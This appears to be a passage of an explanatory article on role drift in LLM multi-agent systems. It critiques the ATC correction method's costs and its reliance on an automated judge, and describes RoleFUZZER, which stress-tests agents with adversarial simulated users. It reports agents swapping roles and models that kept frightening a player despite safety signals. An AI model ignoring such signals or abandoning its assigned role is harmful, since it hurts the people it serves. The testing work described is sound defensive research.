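The simple version would be the natural starting point for a buyer. A rule such as "only the hotel may confirm a booking" is easy to write and check, and a developer can understand why the program flagged a message. It is harder to see what went wrong when a message has a high leakage score.

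### The cost of checking, and who does the judging

The researchers report that ATC raised the average number of model calls per task from 12.4 with prompts alone to 15.2, and the time from 24.3 to 32.4 seconds. These increases seem too low, because ATC rewrites every message and so should need about one extra call per message, or roughly 25 calls in all. If each call takes about two seconds, a task would take close to 50 seconds.

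These figures also suggest that the conversations were short. If each call produced one message, the twelve agents sent about one message each over 12.4 calls. Customer agents in the sales study typically swapped roles around their eighth turn, so the test may reveal little about the stage when a buyer most needs help.

Rewriting fewer messages would save money with a modest loss of quality. When ATC rewrote only messages with an energy above 0.5, it changed 24.7% of all messages, and 85.1% were in role afterward. With a threshold of 0.2, it changed 72.6%, and 92.1% were in role. Rewriting the remaining 27.4% as well added only 1.4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from rewriting the messages with the highest energy, so a program could check every message and rewrite only those.

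The evidence that messages stayed in role depends on the automated judge. The paper doesn't name the judge or report a comparison with human readers. The rewriting model tries to make each message fit the assigned role, and the judge checks whether it does, so a message could satisfy both by opening with a phrase that suits the role. The fall in role-drift energy from 0.41 to 0.11 is even weaker evidence, because ATC uses the same score to guide its corrections.

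Task completion is a more independent measure because it comes from the benchmark. ATC beat the fixed workflow by 9.6 percentage points on this measure. The reported values are averages over three runs, with no indication of how much the runs differed.

### When an agent should step out of its role

A check can do harm if its rules are too broad. For example, a rule against interpreting test results would catch the patient agent that interpreted its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, but it would also catch a patient who writes, "My fasting readings are between 130 and 160. Isn't that high?" A rule against addressing the doctor as if the doctor were the patient would catch the agent but not the worried patient.

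Roles can also change legitimately during a conversation. A car buyer who offers an old car in part exchange becomes a seller for a few messages, and has to describe the car and name a price. A program could handle this by assigning a role for each item, making the agent the buyer of the new car and the seller of the old one. ATC would need a contract that covered both roles, since its roles stay fixed during a run.

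Maliha and colleagues looked for harmful corrections in 100 messages where the agents' responsibilities legitimately overlapped. They found harm in 5.6% of cases with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 18.4% with $\lambda = 2$. These percentages can't be simple counts out of 100, and the paper doesn't explain who judged the harm or how they combined the judgments. Still, it is plausible that harm increases with $\lambda$. When the researchers forced the roles to be completely separate, the agents completed 69.8% of their tasks instead of 76.4%, presumably because more than one role needs to reason and ask for clarification.

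In a negotiation, even a small change in wording could alter an offer. A simple safeguard would be to compare all prices, dates and quantities before and after a rewrite, and hold the message if any differ.

Sometimes leaving the role is the right response. In one *RoleFUZZER* test, models played a menacing character in a game and were told to respect any safety signal from the player. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it ignored such signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73%. A check that looked only for breaks in character would have passed the models that kept frightening the player. A buyer's contract also needs to allow the agent to leave its role in some cases. For example, it could let the agent stop bargaining and consult the traveller when the hotel asks for something the instructions don't cover.

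### Testing before deployment

Developers can look for role swaps before an agent spends anyone's money. *RoleFUZZER* borrows a method from software testing called fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and records which ones cause a failure. Its inputs are simulated users. It uses four kinds of request, four ways of pursuing a request and four principles for each role under test, which gives 64 combinations. A planning model writes scenarios for combinations that it hasn't tried enough, then produces variations on those that led to failures.

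Each test run had 240 conversations and covered at least 89% of the combinations. When the researchers let a model invent difficult users without the list, the same number of conversations covered 39 to 69%. With the list, they also found 26% more types of failure on average. These tests deliberately put the model under pressure, so their failure rates don't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

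The tested roles were a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, the game character and an office agent that uses websites. None was a buyer, and the simulated users mostly wanted help. To test a buyer, a developer would replace these users with simulated sellers. Some could be chatty and others terse. Some could ask the buyer to do the seller's job, such as by saying "Please confirm the reservation for your guest." The buyer's principles could be to keep its budget private, stay within it, leave prices to the seller and never confirm a booking.

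The conversations would also have to be longer. *RoleFUZZER* stopped after eight turns, but many of the swaps in the sales study happened later than that. The seller should therefore delay its final offer in some tests, and the conversation should continue after the booking.

Even if 30 independent conversations contain no swaps, the true swap rate could be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 240 conversations, the limit falls to about 1.2%, provided that the judge misses no swaps. These limits apply only to the sellers tested, because swap rates also depend on the partner. A developer should therefore include sellers that run on several different models and repeat the test when the buyer's model changes.
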